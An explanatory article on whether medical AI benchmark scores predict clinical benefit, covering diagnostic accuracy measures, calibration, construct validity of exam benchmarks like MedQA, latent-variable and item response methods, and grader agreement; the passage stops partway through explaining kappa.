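# Do benchmark results hold in the clinic? Validity and reliability standards for machine learning in healthcare

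## What a benchmark score says and what a clinic needs to know

Machine-learning systems in medicine read scans, estimate which patients are likely to fall ill, and answer clinical questions in writing. Developers usually test a new system first on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases or questions with known answers, and publish the result as a score. The score measures the system's output on those cases, but a hospital considering the system needs to know whether its own patients will do better when its own staff can see the output.

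A tool that detects abnormal chest X-rays accurately in tests may not speed up lung cancer diagnosis in hospitals. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes approved software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Earlier tests had found high sensitivity and specificity, which means roughly that the tool caught most of the abnormal images and cleared most of the normal ones. Hospitals needed to know whether it would also get people with lung cancer a CT scan, and then a diagnosis, sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, LungIMPACT, that switched the queue-sorting on or off by the day across five hospital trusts and 93,326 X-rays. The median wait for a radiologist's report was 34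 hours with the sorting on and 47 hours with it off. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median wait for a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the sorting on and 46 days with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quoted Woznitza's explanation that the delay was caused by everything after the report, from telling the patient to finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot. This doesn't contradict the earlier accuracy figures, which were about images and didn't cover the waiting times the hospitals were asking about.

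### The basic measures

Suppose that a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease in question. (These are made-up numbers, for easy arithmetic.)

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Model clears the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 90 of 270, or 33%. So two in three people flagged don't have the disease, even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high.

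Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider positive predictive value (PPV) more relevant to the clinic than sensitivity or specificity. PPV is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, so a doctor can use it when the model flags someone. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients' true condition, which nobody knows yet when the model runs. PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

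Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is the most familiar measure and often the least useful. In the table it is 81%. A model that cleared all 1,000 patients would be 90% accurate but would miss everyone with the condition. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns of this problem in screening for rare conditions.

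Most models output a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. If the threshold is lowered, sensitivity rises or stays the same, and specificity falls or stays the same. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. With 100 ill and 900 healthy patients there are 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and an AUROC of 0.91 would mean that the model ranks the ill patient higher in about 81,900 of them.

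Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low across the board. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though patients at extreme risk would then look safe. The division would worsen calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. With a well-calibrated model, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease.

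Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, a threshold of 10% gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives. The sensitivity was therefore 95%, the specificity 64% and the PPV 72%. The AUROC was 0.91, so the model ranked patients well by risk, but it underestimated the risks themselves. There were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful" by itself, and that even good ranking and good calibration together don't justify using a model to guide surgery. Whether to use it depends on the harm of missing a cancer compared with the harm of operating needlessly. The 10% threshold makes sense only if it is acceptable to perform up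 to nine needless major operations for each one that a patient needed.

### What the model is compared with, and on whom

All of these figures depend on what is taken as the truth. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the terms used in diagnostic research. The index test is the test under evaluation, which for a machine-learning system means the model's output. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing who has the condition, such as a biopsy or an expert panel. The paper reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard without errors, which is rare.

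The chest X-ray trial shows why the choice can matter. Where the tool and the radiologist's report disagreed, expert readers reviewed the image, and Woznitza and colleagues used the experts' verdict as the reference standard. For nodules (small round spots on the lung), the experts agreed with 1,306 of the tool's flags and rejected 5,783 as false positives. But 65 lung cancers were later found in the first group and 150 in the second. The experts may have read every image correctly, because a person with lung cancer can have an X-ray that shows no nodule. A hospital manager who read "false positive" as "no cancer" would therefore have badly misunderstood the table. These counts cover only the disputed X-rays, so they don't describe the tool's overall accuracy.

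It also matters where the test patients came from. Internal validation tests a model on people from the same population that supplied its training data, usually by holding some of them back. External validation tests the finished model on people from a different place, period or setting. The ADNEX figures above are external because the developers used data on 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women joined a separate study between 2015 and 2019.

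The word "validation" is confusing because machine-learning researchers often use it for data that help to tune a model, which is close to the opposite of an independent test. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) prefer "evaluation" in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models. They also write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they have a point, since passing a test in one hospital doesn't show that a model will work in another.

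Internal validation is much more common than external validation. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in the care of end-stage kidney disease, examined 83 studies in detail and found some form of internal validation in 97.6% of them and external validation in 26.5%. None included testing on patients followed forward in time in its main evaluation.

### Validity and reliability

A bathroom scale that reads 5 kg too high shows 75 kg every morning for a person who weighs 70 kg. The scale is reliable, because repeated measurements under the same conditions agree, but it isn't valid, because 75 kg isn't the person's weight. Another scale might read 66 kg one day and 74 kg the next, averaging 70 kg. It has no constant error, but it is unreliable, and a doctor adjusting a drug dose to a single morning's reading would be no better off with it.

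Repetition exposes the second scale and does nothing to expose the first. Benchmarks have the same weakness: a model can get the same high score on every run without having the ability that people take the score to measure. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, built a striking case. They took a small language model that can process only text and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had never seen an X-ray. It had picked up patterns in the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark, and running the test again would only have confirmed its lead. (Validity has several types, which need separate checks.)

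### From the score to the patient

Anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence about patients is making several inferences at once, usually without spelling them out:

1. The benchmark measures the task that the clinic needs done.
2. The labels, meaning the answers that count as correct, are sound.
3. The patients in the benchmark are comparable with the clinic's own.
4. The people who receive the output act well on it.
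5. Patients fare better as a result.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. The text-only X-ray model wasn't doing the task, and better labels would not have helped. A model can also reproduce its labels faithfully when the labels are wrong, or when they correctly record something other than what the clinic cares about, such as nodules rather than cancer.

A test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, according to Bossuyt and colleagues, so results from one group of patients may not hold for another. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, gives the example of software that reads images of the retina, with a sensitivity of 87% in a trial and 60% in the field. Among 100 people with the eye disease, the software would miss 40 instead of 13. Different patients, different cameras and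 hurried staff could all contribute to such a drop, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

Results in the clinic also depend on the software that delivers the model's output and the people who use it. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a prototype that screens photographs for mouth and gum disease, found a fault in how the system mapped the model's categories, which no measure of the model's own accuracy could have revealed. Even when the software delivers the output correctly, staff can trust it too much or too little. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises research in which clinicians followed wrong advice from an AI system although they could have spotted the error, and made worse decisions than they would have made without the system.

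The chest X-ray trial may have had the reverse problem, with radiologists ignoring the tool's flags. In 53 of its 558 lung cancers, the tool marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something. Some of those cancers were probably harder to see, so ignored flags probably don't explain the whole difference, but the group is worth investigating.

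The final inference clearly failed in LungIMPACT, where radiologists' reports came sooner but patients were no better off. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of the wider field, finds that people often treat strong results on past data as evidence of clinical value, which skips the inferences in between.

### Three kinds of system

The inferences are the same for every medical AI system, but the weak ones differ, because the benchmarks differ.

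Image classifiers take a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and output a finding or a score for that finding. Their benchmarks are collections of images with labels from expert readers or from a later test such as a biopsy. The two-by-two table fits these systems well. Most doubts are about who supplied the labels and which patients the images came from. Lung cancer was present in only 0.6% of the X-rays in LungIMPACT, and a benchmark with a large share of cancers would poorly predict how many false alarms to expect in a clinic where cancer is that rare.

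Risk models use health records (age, diagnoses, blood results, vital signs) to estimate the probability that a condition is present or an event will happen. Handler mentions one that used wearable monitors to predict deterioration in hospital patients 8 to 24 hours earlier than the standard alerts. The benchmark is typically a set of past records, and predictions are scored against what those records show happened next. Calibration matters more here than for a system that only picks out suspicious images, because the doctor may act on the percentage itself.

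Free-text answers from language models are hard to sort into a two-by-two table. The older benchmarks for these models are exams, scored by the share of questions answered correctly, and they are now of little use for comparing current models. When the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, assembled a set of benchmarks to compare models, it had to discard three tests of medical knowledge because scores had bunched near the top. The benchmarks it kept are closer to clinical work. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians, and graders mark each reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that case. PhysicianBench gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated health record, such as retrieving results and documenting a decision, and counts a task as done only if the model passes every checkpoint. On an index that averages five such benchmarks, the best models,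 Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, all scored about 49 out of 100.

The index averages partial credit on some tasks with all-or-nothing marks on others, so a score of 49 doesn't mean "right about half the time". Comparisons with doctors are also easy to misread. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reproduces a chart in which OpenAI's product scores 59.0 on HealthBench Professional and physicians' written answers score 43.7. The product did better at writing replies that meet the criteria, but no patient was involved, so the result can't show whether anyone would have received better care.

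The same generation of models can score poorly on harder cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with the patient's own scans, and scored the answers against what had happened to the patient. The best systems passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5. But the set included only cases with a feature that experts expected to mislead a pattern-matcher, and with so few cases, the best pass rate of 25% has a confidence interval from 13% to 42%. *ClinEdge* is good evidence that these failures exist and that different companies' systems share them, but it doesn't show how often they would happen in an ordinary week at a clinic.

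The most helpful evidence would show directly that models with higher scores do better in practice, but language-model benchmarks seldom come with it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address how their scores relate to clinical performance. Studies also often lack the patient data needed to produce such evidence. Handler describes a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients.

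## Checking that the benchmark measures the clinical skill claimed

Psychologists have long tested for things they can't measure directly, such as intelligence or depression. They call these constructs, and psychometrics is the science of designing tests for them. "Medical knowledge" and "clinical reasoning" are constructs too. A company that presents a model's exam score as a sign of medical knowledge needs evidence for that inference, just as a psychologist does when inferring the severity of a patient's depression from a questionnaire score.

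Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A typical question describes a patient in a short paragraph, called a vignette, and asks for the diagnosis or the right drug.

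Researchers have checked how doctors' scores on the exam relate to their later careers. Candidates have also spent years in medical school, where teachers watch them deal with patients, so the exam has to check only part of what a doctor needs. Neither applies to a language model, and Alaa and colleagues see no good reason to assume that a pass means the same for a model as for a person.

### What psychometrics asks of a test

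The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in a 1955 paper. The classical theory that followed has three kinds of validity, which Alaa and colleagues illustrate with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from 1961.

Content validity is how well a test's items represent everything the test is meant to measure. A 1982 study compared the Beck questionnaire with the nine criteria for depression in the American psychiatric manual of the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two partly, and left out the ninth, agitation. For a medical exam benchmark, the equivalent check is to list what doctors do (diagnose, prescribe, monitor, explain and so on) and count the questions on each task.

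Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts a separate outcome that matters. For the Beck questionnaire, the outcome could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made around the same time, or a suicide attempt years later. For MedQA, it could be the model's accuracy in diagnosing real patients.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Scores should agree more with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) than with measures of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a medical exam correlated as closely with their scores in school mathematics as with their success in diagnosis, it would be hard to call the exam a test of medical knowledge in particular. The chest X-ray benchmark that a text-only model topped lacked construct validity because a model could score highly without looking at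 an X-ray.

Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that all of this evidence bears on a single question, whether a particular interpretation of the score is justified. On this view, a test can be valid for one interpretation and not for another. MedQA might be a valid measure of whether a model can recall what American medical students learn, but a poor measure of whether it can manage patients on a ward. Messick described two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test can leave out part of the construct, as a multiple-choice paper leaves out taking a patient's history. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as some models having seen the questions during training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* found that 49 of its 56 medical benchmarks did nothing to address that risk.

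Michael Kane turned the unified view into a working method. The tester writes out every inference between the answers and the final decision, then looks for evidence for each, starting with the weakest. The five inferences that lead from a benchmark score to a patient's health can be tested this way. An exam adds another inference, that a model which does well on these questions would do well on similar ones. A MedQA score is evidence for that inference, but not for the claim that the model would do well with real patients. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that models disappoint in use because of unstated assumptions like these, rather than bad benchmark design. Some benchmarks are badly designed, including the chest X-ray one, but the paper is right that even a good benchmark cannot settle some of the assumptions, such as whether a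 stand-in outcome resembles the real one.

### Matching exam questions to hospital patients

Alaa and colleagues tested whether performance on exam questions carries over to real patients, using records from a large academic medical centre. They classed the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis and translated it into a standard code. Then they searched the hospital's records for progress notes in which a doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", and matched 10 such cases to each question. They tested each model on the exam questions and then on the corresponding clinical decisions.

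The measure they cared about was a conditional probability:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA)

If a correct exam answer guaranteed a correct clinical decision, α would be 1. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is calculated from those three.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Real-case accuracy | α | Implied real-case accuracy after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
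| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues point out that α is only a little higher than each model's overall accuracy on real cases, and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical decision. That comparison somewhat understates MedQA's predictive value, because the overall figure already includes the cases that α describes. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on cases whose exam question the model got wrong. If both accuracy columns cover the same questions, we can calculate that second figure. Llama 3 got 54% of the questions right, so 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × (accuracy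 after a wrong answer), which gives about 0.39.

By this measure, GPT-4's exam answers barely predicted its performance on real cases. It was right in 29% of real cases on topics where it had answered the exam question correctly, and in 26% where it had answered incorrectly. For PMY MedLlama the figures were 45% and 9%, so its exam answers did help identify the topics it handled better. Llama 3 had the highest α, at 0.56, but this still means it got 44% of real cases wrong on topics where it had answered the exam question correctly.

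The exam was worse at ranking the models. GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on real cases, while Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on real cases. Across all seven models the two rankings have a correlation of about zero, although seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. (The paper's text puts GPT-4 at the top of MedQA, but its table gives that place to PMY MedLlama. The argument survives either way, since both did much less well on real cases.)

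There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so its score of 0.28 may partly measure its tendency not to answer. The matching was also crude. A question about which antibiotic to start could be matched with a note in which a doctor continues that antibiotic on day five, and Alaa and colleagues accept that researchers need a better measure of clinical similarity. Finally, MedQA lists possible answers, unlike a patient's notes, and the models' accuracy on MedQA fell as the number of options rose, so some of the drop on real cases comes from the change of format.

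The content also differed. MedQA had too many diagnostic questions and too few about treatment, and the hospital notes contained far more medical concepts than the vignettes, many of them irrelevant to the decision. All seven models are now old, so the experiment is most useful as proof that a hospital can run this kind of check with records it already has.

### What a moderate correlation allows

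The best evidence for exam benchmarks comes from *Questioning Our Questions*, a meta-analysis by Kim and Yoon (2025) presented at the BioNLP workshop. They compared 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models, taken from 168 studies, with the same models' benchmark scores. MedQA scores tracked the clinical results most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Medical benchmarks correlated more closely with each other, at 0.79 on average.

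Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to use in a decision. Tau is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, 76% of pairs were in the same order and 24% were in opposite orders. Someone who always picked the model with the higher MedQA score would therefore pick the clinically better one about three times in four.

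That's good enough for cutting forty candidate models down to five, but much less useful for choosing among the five. The 76% is an average that includes easy pairs, in which one model is strong and the other weak. For models with similar exam scores, the figure must be closer to 50%, and the leading models' scores are now clustered near the top.

A correlation between exam and clinic scores also doesn't show how well any model will do in the clinic. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower in the clinic than in the exam, the correlation would still be 1, but a hospital that expected exam-level performance would overestimate every model by 40 points.

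The correlation of 0.59 may be too high or too low. Kim and Yoon's "clinical performance" is mostly performance on other tests. Of the evaluations, 66% used multiple-choice questions, and vignettes, quizzes and board exams supplied more than three quarters of the material. MedQA is also multiple-choice, which probably raises the correlation. Its scores tracked results on board-exam questions well, but tracked results on vignettes and patients' common questions considerably less well. They also poorly predicted communication with patients, overall management and extracting information from records. But many of the studies were small, and Kim and Yoon had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because they couldn't find published ones. Such noise usually lowers a correlation.

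In their results, MedQA correlated with clinical performance only slightly more strongly than two non-medical benchmarks did. The correlation was about 0.54 for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and about 0.52 for HumanEval, a test of writing computer code. Much of MedQA's predictive power may therefore come from something that all these benchmarks share.

### Benchmarks made from clinical material

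One remedy for exams that leave out so much clinical work is to make benchmarks from the documents that doctors and patients write. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks include sorting patients by urgency, finding symptoms in a note, predicting outcomes and assigning billing codes. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored highest, at 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that had scored 92 on a USMLE dataset, scored 44.2.

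Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) credited the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model and took the lower figure to mean that the model could handle fewer than half of the tasks. But the BRIDGE score, like the InclusionMed index, averages unlike measures, so the difference between the two figures means little. The best BRIDGE result was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, but only 9.9 for matching text to standard medical codes.

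The score also depended heavily on the instructions. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to each prompt, Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest of any model, though its medical ability had not changed. They suggest that the examples clarified the task's definitions, which implies that some of the lost marks reflected unclear instructions rather than a lack of clinical skill. BRIDGE is still valuable because it shows which tasks models do badly. An exam score of 92, for example, would not reveal that a model can't assign billing codes.

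A cleaner comparison uses one team's questions at several distances from the patient. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten current models three sets of Chinese-language items:

| Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 319 guideline questions | A multiple-choice question about a stated recommendation | 0.975 to 0.997 |
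| 852 standardised scenarios | A clinical question with the facts needed to answer it | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| 365 laboratory scenarios | A real laboratory report, with the clinical problem left unstated | 0.182 to 0.447 |

Every model got between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline questions right, so those questions can't rank the models. On the laboratory reports, the models were fairly good at picking out the relevant information (0.770 on average) but poor at recommending what to do (0.160). A model that can recall a guideline may still fail to use it when nobody has pointed out which guideline applies.

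Here too, the models lost some points for reasons that have little to do with clinical skill. They averaged only 0.165 at matching the report to evidence, but a reply had to name a supporting source to earn those points, which a competent doctor might not bother to do. Zhao and colleagues also found that two of the models scored higher when told to write longer replies, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. They warn that the sets differ in format and marking as well as difficulty, so the drop in scores from one set to the next has several causes.

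Which product scores highest can depend on the test material. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with specialised products for doctors and concluded that the general-purpose models did better. The products included OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature that the company estimates 40% of physicians use. In a scathing report on the first version, included in the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer thought that the basic observation might be "directionally correct" but that fundamental design flaws undermined the conclusions. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026 used MedQA, HealthBench and real clinical queries, and reached the same conclusion as the first. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Feng and colleagues that found the opposite.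 In that study, physicians in the matching specialty graded answers to real questions from the point of care, and a specialised tool scored highest.

Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest how both findings could be true. OpenEvidence ranked seventh of ten on their standardised scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because they used OpenEvidence through its website, unlike the other models. Still, a product can evidently rank near the bottom on one kind of clinical question and at the top on another, so which medical AI is better depends on the task. Spichak, a journalist who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, adds that there is little independent evidence on whether either sort of tool improves patients' outcomes.

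### What the questions leave out

Criterion studies are expensive, but anyone with a benchmark's questions can check its content validity. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks by patient, topic and purpose. Two physicians judged 97% of a sample of its labels reasonable. The team, all Apple employees, then compared the results with a US national survey of visits to doctors' offices.

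| Purpose | Share of benchmark queries | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 4.6% of queries mentioned an older adult, and 6.4% mentioned a child. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%, and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. Of the 73 queries that involved suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a collection of forum posts and only 9 from the newer benchmarks, which include the conversational one. A developer could therefore report a high average score for a chatbot while having almost no evidence about how it responds to a suicidal user in conversation.

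Office visits are a debatable basis for comparison because people may not ask a chatbot what they would ask a doctor. Logs of real chatbot use would be a better guide. About 17% of the queries are also artificial cases about sleep and fitness data, generated from 857 originals, which lower the share of every other category. Leaving them out would raise the share for chronic disease only to about 6.7%, so the gap would remain. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that these benchmarks give hardly any grounds for saying whether models do worse on the missing topics.

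A benchmark can cover the right patients and still miss part of the clinical skill it claims to measure. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that medical educators have never agreed on a definition of clinical reasoning. Their working definition includes gathering evidence over time, revising one's understanding of the problem and justifying a plan. They find no existing instrument that measures all of these. One benchmark presented as a test of diagnostic reasoning scores models by how much their text overlaps with a reference text.

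The parts of a clinical skill that a benchmark leaves out can be the ones models do worst. In one study that Jiang and colleagues review, 21 leading models worked through 29 cases stage by stage. They did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the start, where they tended to settle on one possibility too soon instead of keeping several open. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

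### Separating ability from the features of the test

If a school mathematics test predicts clinical performance nearly as well as a medical exam does, the two tests may measure much the same thing. Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence tests and study it with latent-variable models, which are statistical models that explain observed scores by a smaller number of hidden abilities.

The usual equation in factor analysis is x = Lf + e. The term x is a list of one model's benchmark scores, f is its hidden abilities (called factors), L contains the weights for how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is whatever is peculiar to a benchmark, such as odd phrasing or a strict answer format. With invented weights, a MedQA score might be 0.7 times general ability plus 0.3 times medical knowledge plus an error. Researchers estimate the actual weights from the correlations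 between benchmarks across many models. If MedQA tests medical knowledge, it should share a factor with other medical tests, and scores on mathematics tests should depend on that factor much less.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a study of general benchmarks in which Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models. They found one factor that influenced every benchmark and accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and called it "artificial general ability", by analogy with general intelligence in people. Kearns suspects that such factors partly reflect model size. Bigger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores rise together even on tests that have little in common.

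Kearns's remedy is a "structured capabilities" model in which model size influences the hidden abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with room for error. He fitted it to results for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The suspicious dominant factor disappeared, the fit improved on measures that penalise complexity, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a rival method did. None of the 19 tasks is medical (they include detecting sarcasm and recommending films), so the results support the method but are not direct evidence about MedQA. They are still a good reason to be wary when a medical benchmark's main evidence of validity is that large models beat small ones.

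Item response theory works on single questions instead of whole benchmarks. It treats the chance of a correct answer as a function of the model's ability, written θ, and three properties of the question:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak models, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If a question has five options, so that c is 0.2, and a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly. That chance is about 90% if the model's ability is two units higher and about 30% if it is two units lower. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the simplest version, which keeps only the difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

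Unlike a plain percentage, item response theory does not count every question equally. A question that every model gets right adds nothing to the comparison, and one that the strongest models get wrong more often than the weakest probably has a faulty answer key. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 71 models on a benchmark modelled on the USMLE, after checking that the questions within each of 11 topics measured a single ability. They found that some models were insensitive to question difficulty, which an average score would hide. Item response theory corrects for difficulty, but θ is still only the ability to answer questions of that kind. Researchers still have to show that it is related to how well a model performs with patients.

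All these methods need many models, which medical studies rarely have. Zhao and colleagues' rankings of ten models on two open-ended question sets had a correlation of 0.19, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.51 to 0.73, so the rankings could be opposed or in close agreement. If the true correlation were Kim and Yoon's 0.59, a study of ten models would typically give an interval from about −0.06 to 0.89, one of 30 models from 0.29 to 0.78, and one of 100 models from 0.45 to 0.71.

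Having too few models is a bigger problem for factor analysis, which estimates many correlations at once. An early attempt by Burnell and colleagues with 29 models scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, while social scientists expect at least 0.90. Adding models helps less than it seems, because many are near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing the redundant ones. Developers also tend to release only models that have done well in their own tests, so the available models aren't a representative sample.

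### Checking a benchmark step by step

*Beyond the Leaderboard* presents MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks, six of which concern validity. To meet those six, a benchmark must cover the claimed skills, simulate clinical settings realistically, distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, correlate with clinical performance, give consistent results across its parts, and support its results with statistical tests. Of the 56 benchmarks assessed, only 54% came with a convincing analysis of their content, and 38% used highly realistic scenarios. The criteria are sensible, but a benchmark could satisfy most of them and still be wrong for a particular hospital. The following procedure starts from the hospital's question.

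1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the task, the user and the setting. "The model has strong medical knowledge" is too vague to test. "The model can tell a junior doctor on a general ward which of a patient's regular drugs to change after a new blood test" is specific enough to be wrong.

2. Define the domain of work from records. For the blood-test claim, the hospital could list every result over three months that should have prompted someone to review a patient's drugs. It would then count how many concerned the kidneys, the liver or potassium, how old the patients were, and how often the right answer was to change nothing. This last group is easy to forget, and a benchmark without it can't reveal a model that always recommends a change.

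3. Sample items from that list at random. Rare and dangerous situations may need extra cases, and in that event the analyst should report them separately or weight them back to their true share. Someone who already has a public benchmark in mind can compare its questions with the list, as Rajkomar and colleagues did.

4. Choose a criterion that is separate from the benchmark and closer to the patient. Another multiple-choice test won't do. Ward pharmacists who see the full record could decide what should have happened, and later blood tests would show whether a change had worked.

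5. Test the correlation, after deciding what result would count as failure. With dozens of models, the analyst can compare their rankings on the benchmark and the criterion, and should include an unrelated benchmark such as school mathematics as a control. With one model, the analyst can match each benchmark item to real cases and compare accuracy after right and wrong answers. If the model handles 80% of real cases correctly after a right answer and 78% after a wrong one, the benchmark is telling the hospital almost nothing. It is also worth deleting the blood results from the questions and running the benchmark again. If the score barely falls, the model wasn't using them.

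A hospital that has done all this has its own set of marked cases, and may reasonably prefer to use those to choose a model and ignore the public benchmark. Alaa and colleagues argue that the work is still worth sharing. Hospitals could check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validity results. No patient data would leave the hospital, and smaller hospitals could see which benchmarks had proved valid at hospitals like theirs.

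## Checking the reliability of the labels and of the model

A hospital that labels its own cases still needs to check the reliability of both the labels and the model. If two pharmacists would label the same case differently, or if the model gives a different answer when asked the same question again, the score contains noise that better questions can't remove.

### Who made the labels and how far they agree

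In many imaging benchmarks, the "correct" answer is a clinician's reading of the same image that the model receives. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that this was usual among 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. Of these datasets, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The developers of the rest, about a third, didn't specify the number.

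A single grader is risky because experts often disagree. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. They cite a comparison in which two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays without seeing each other's answers and disagreed about 22% of the teeth. Agreement of 78% sounds respectable, but two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

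κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

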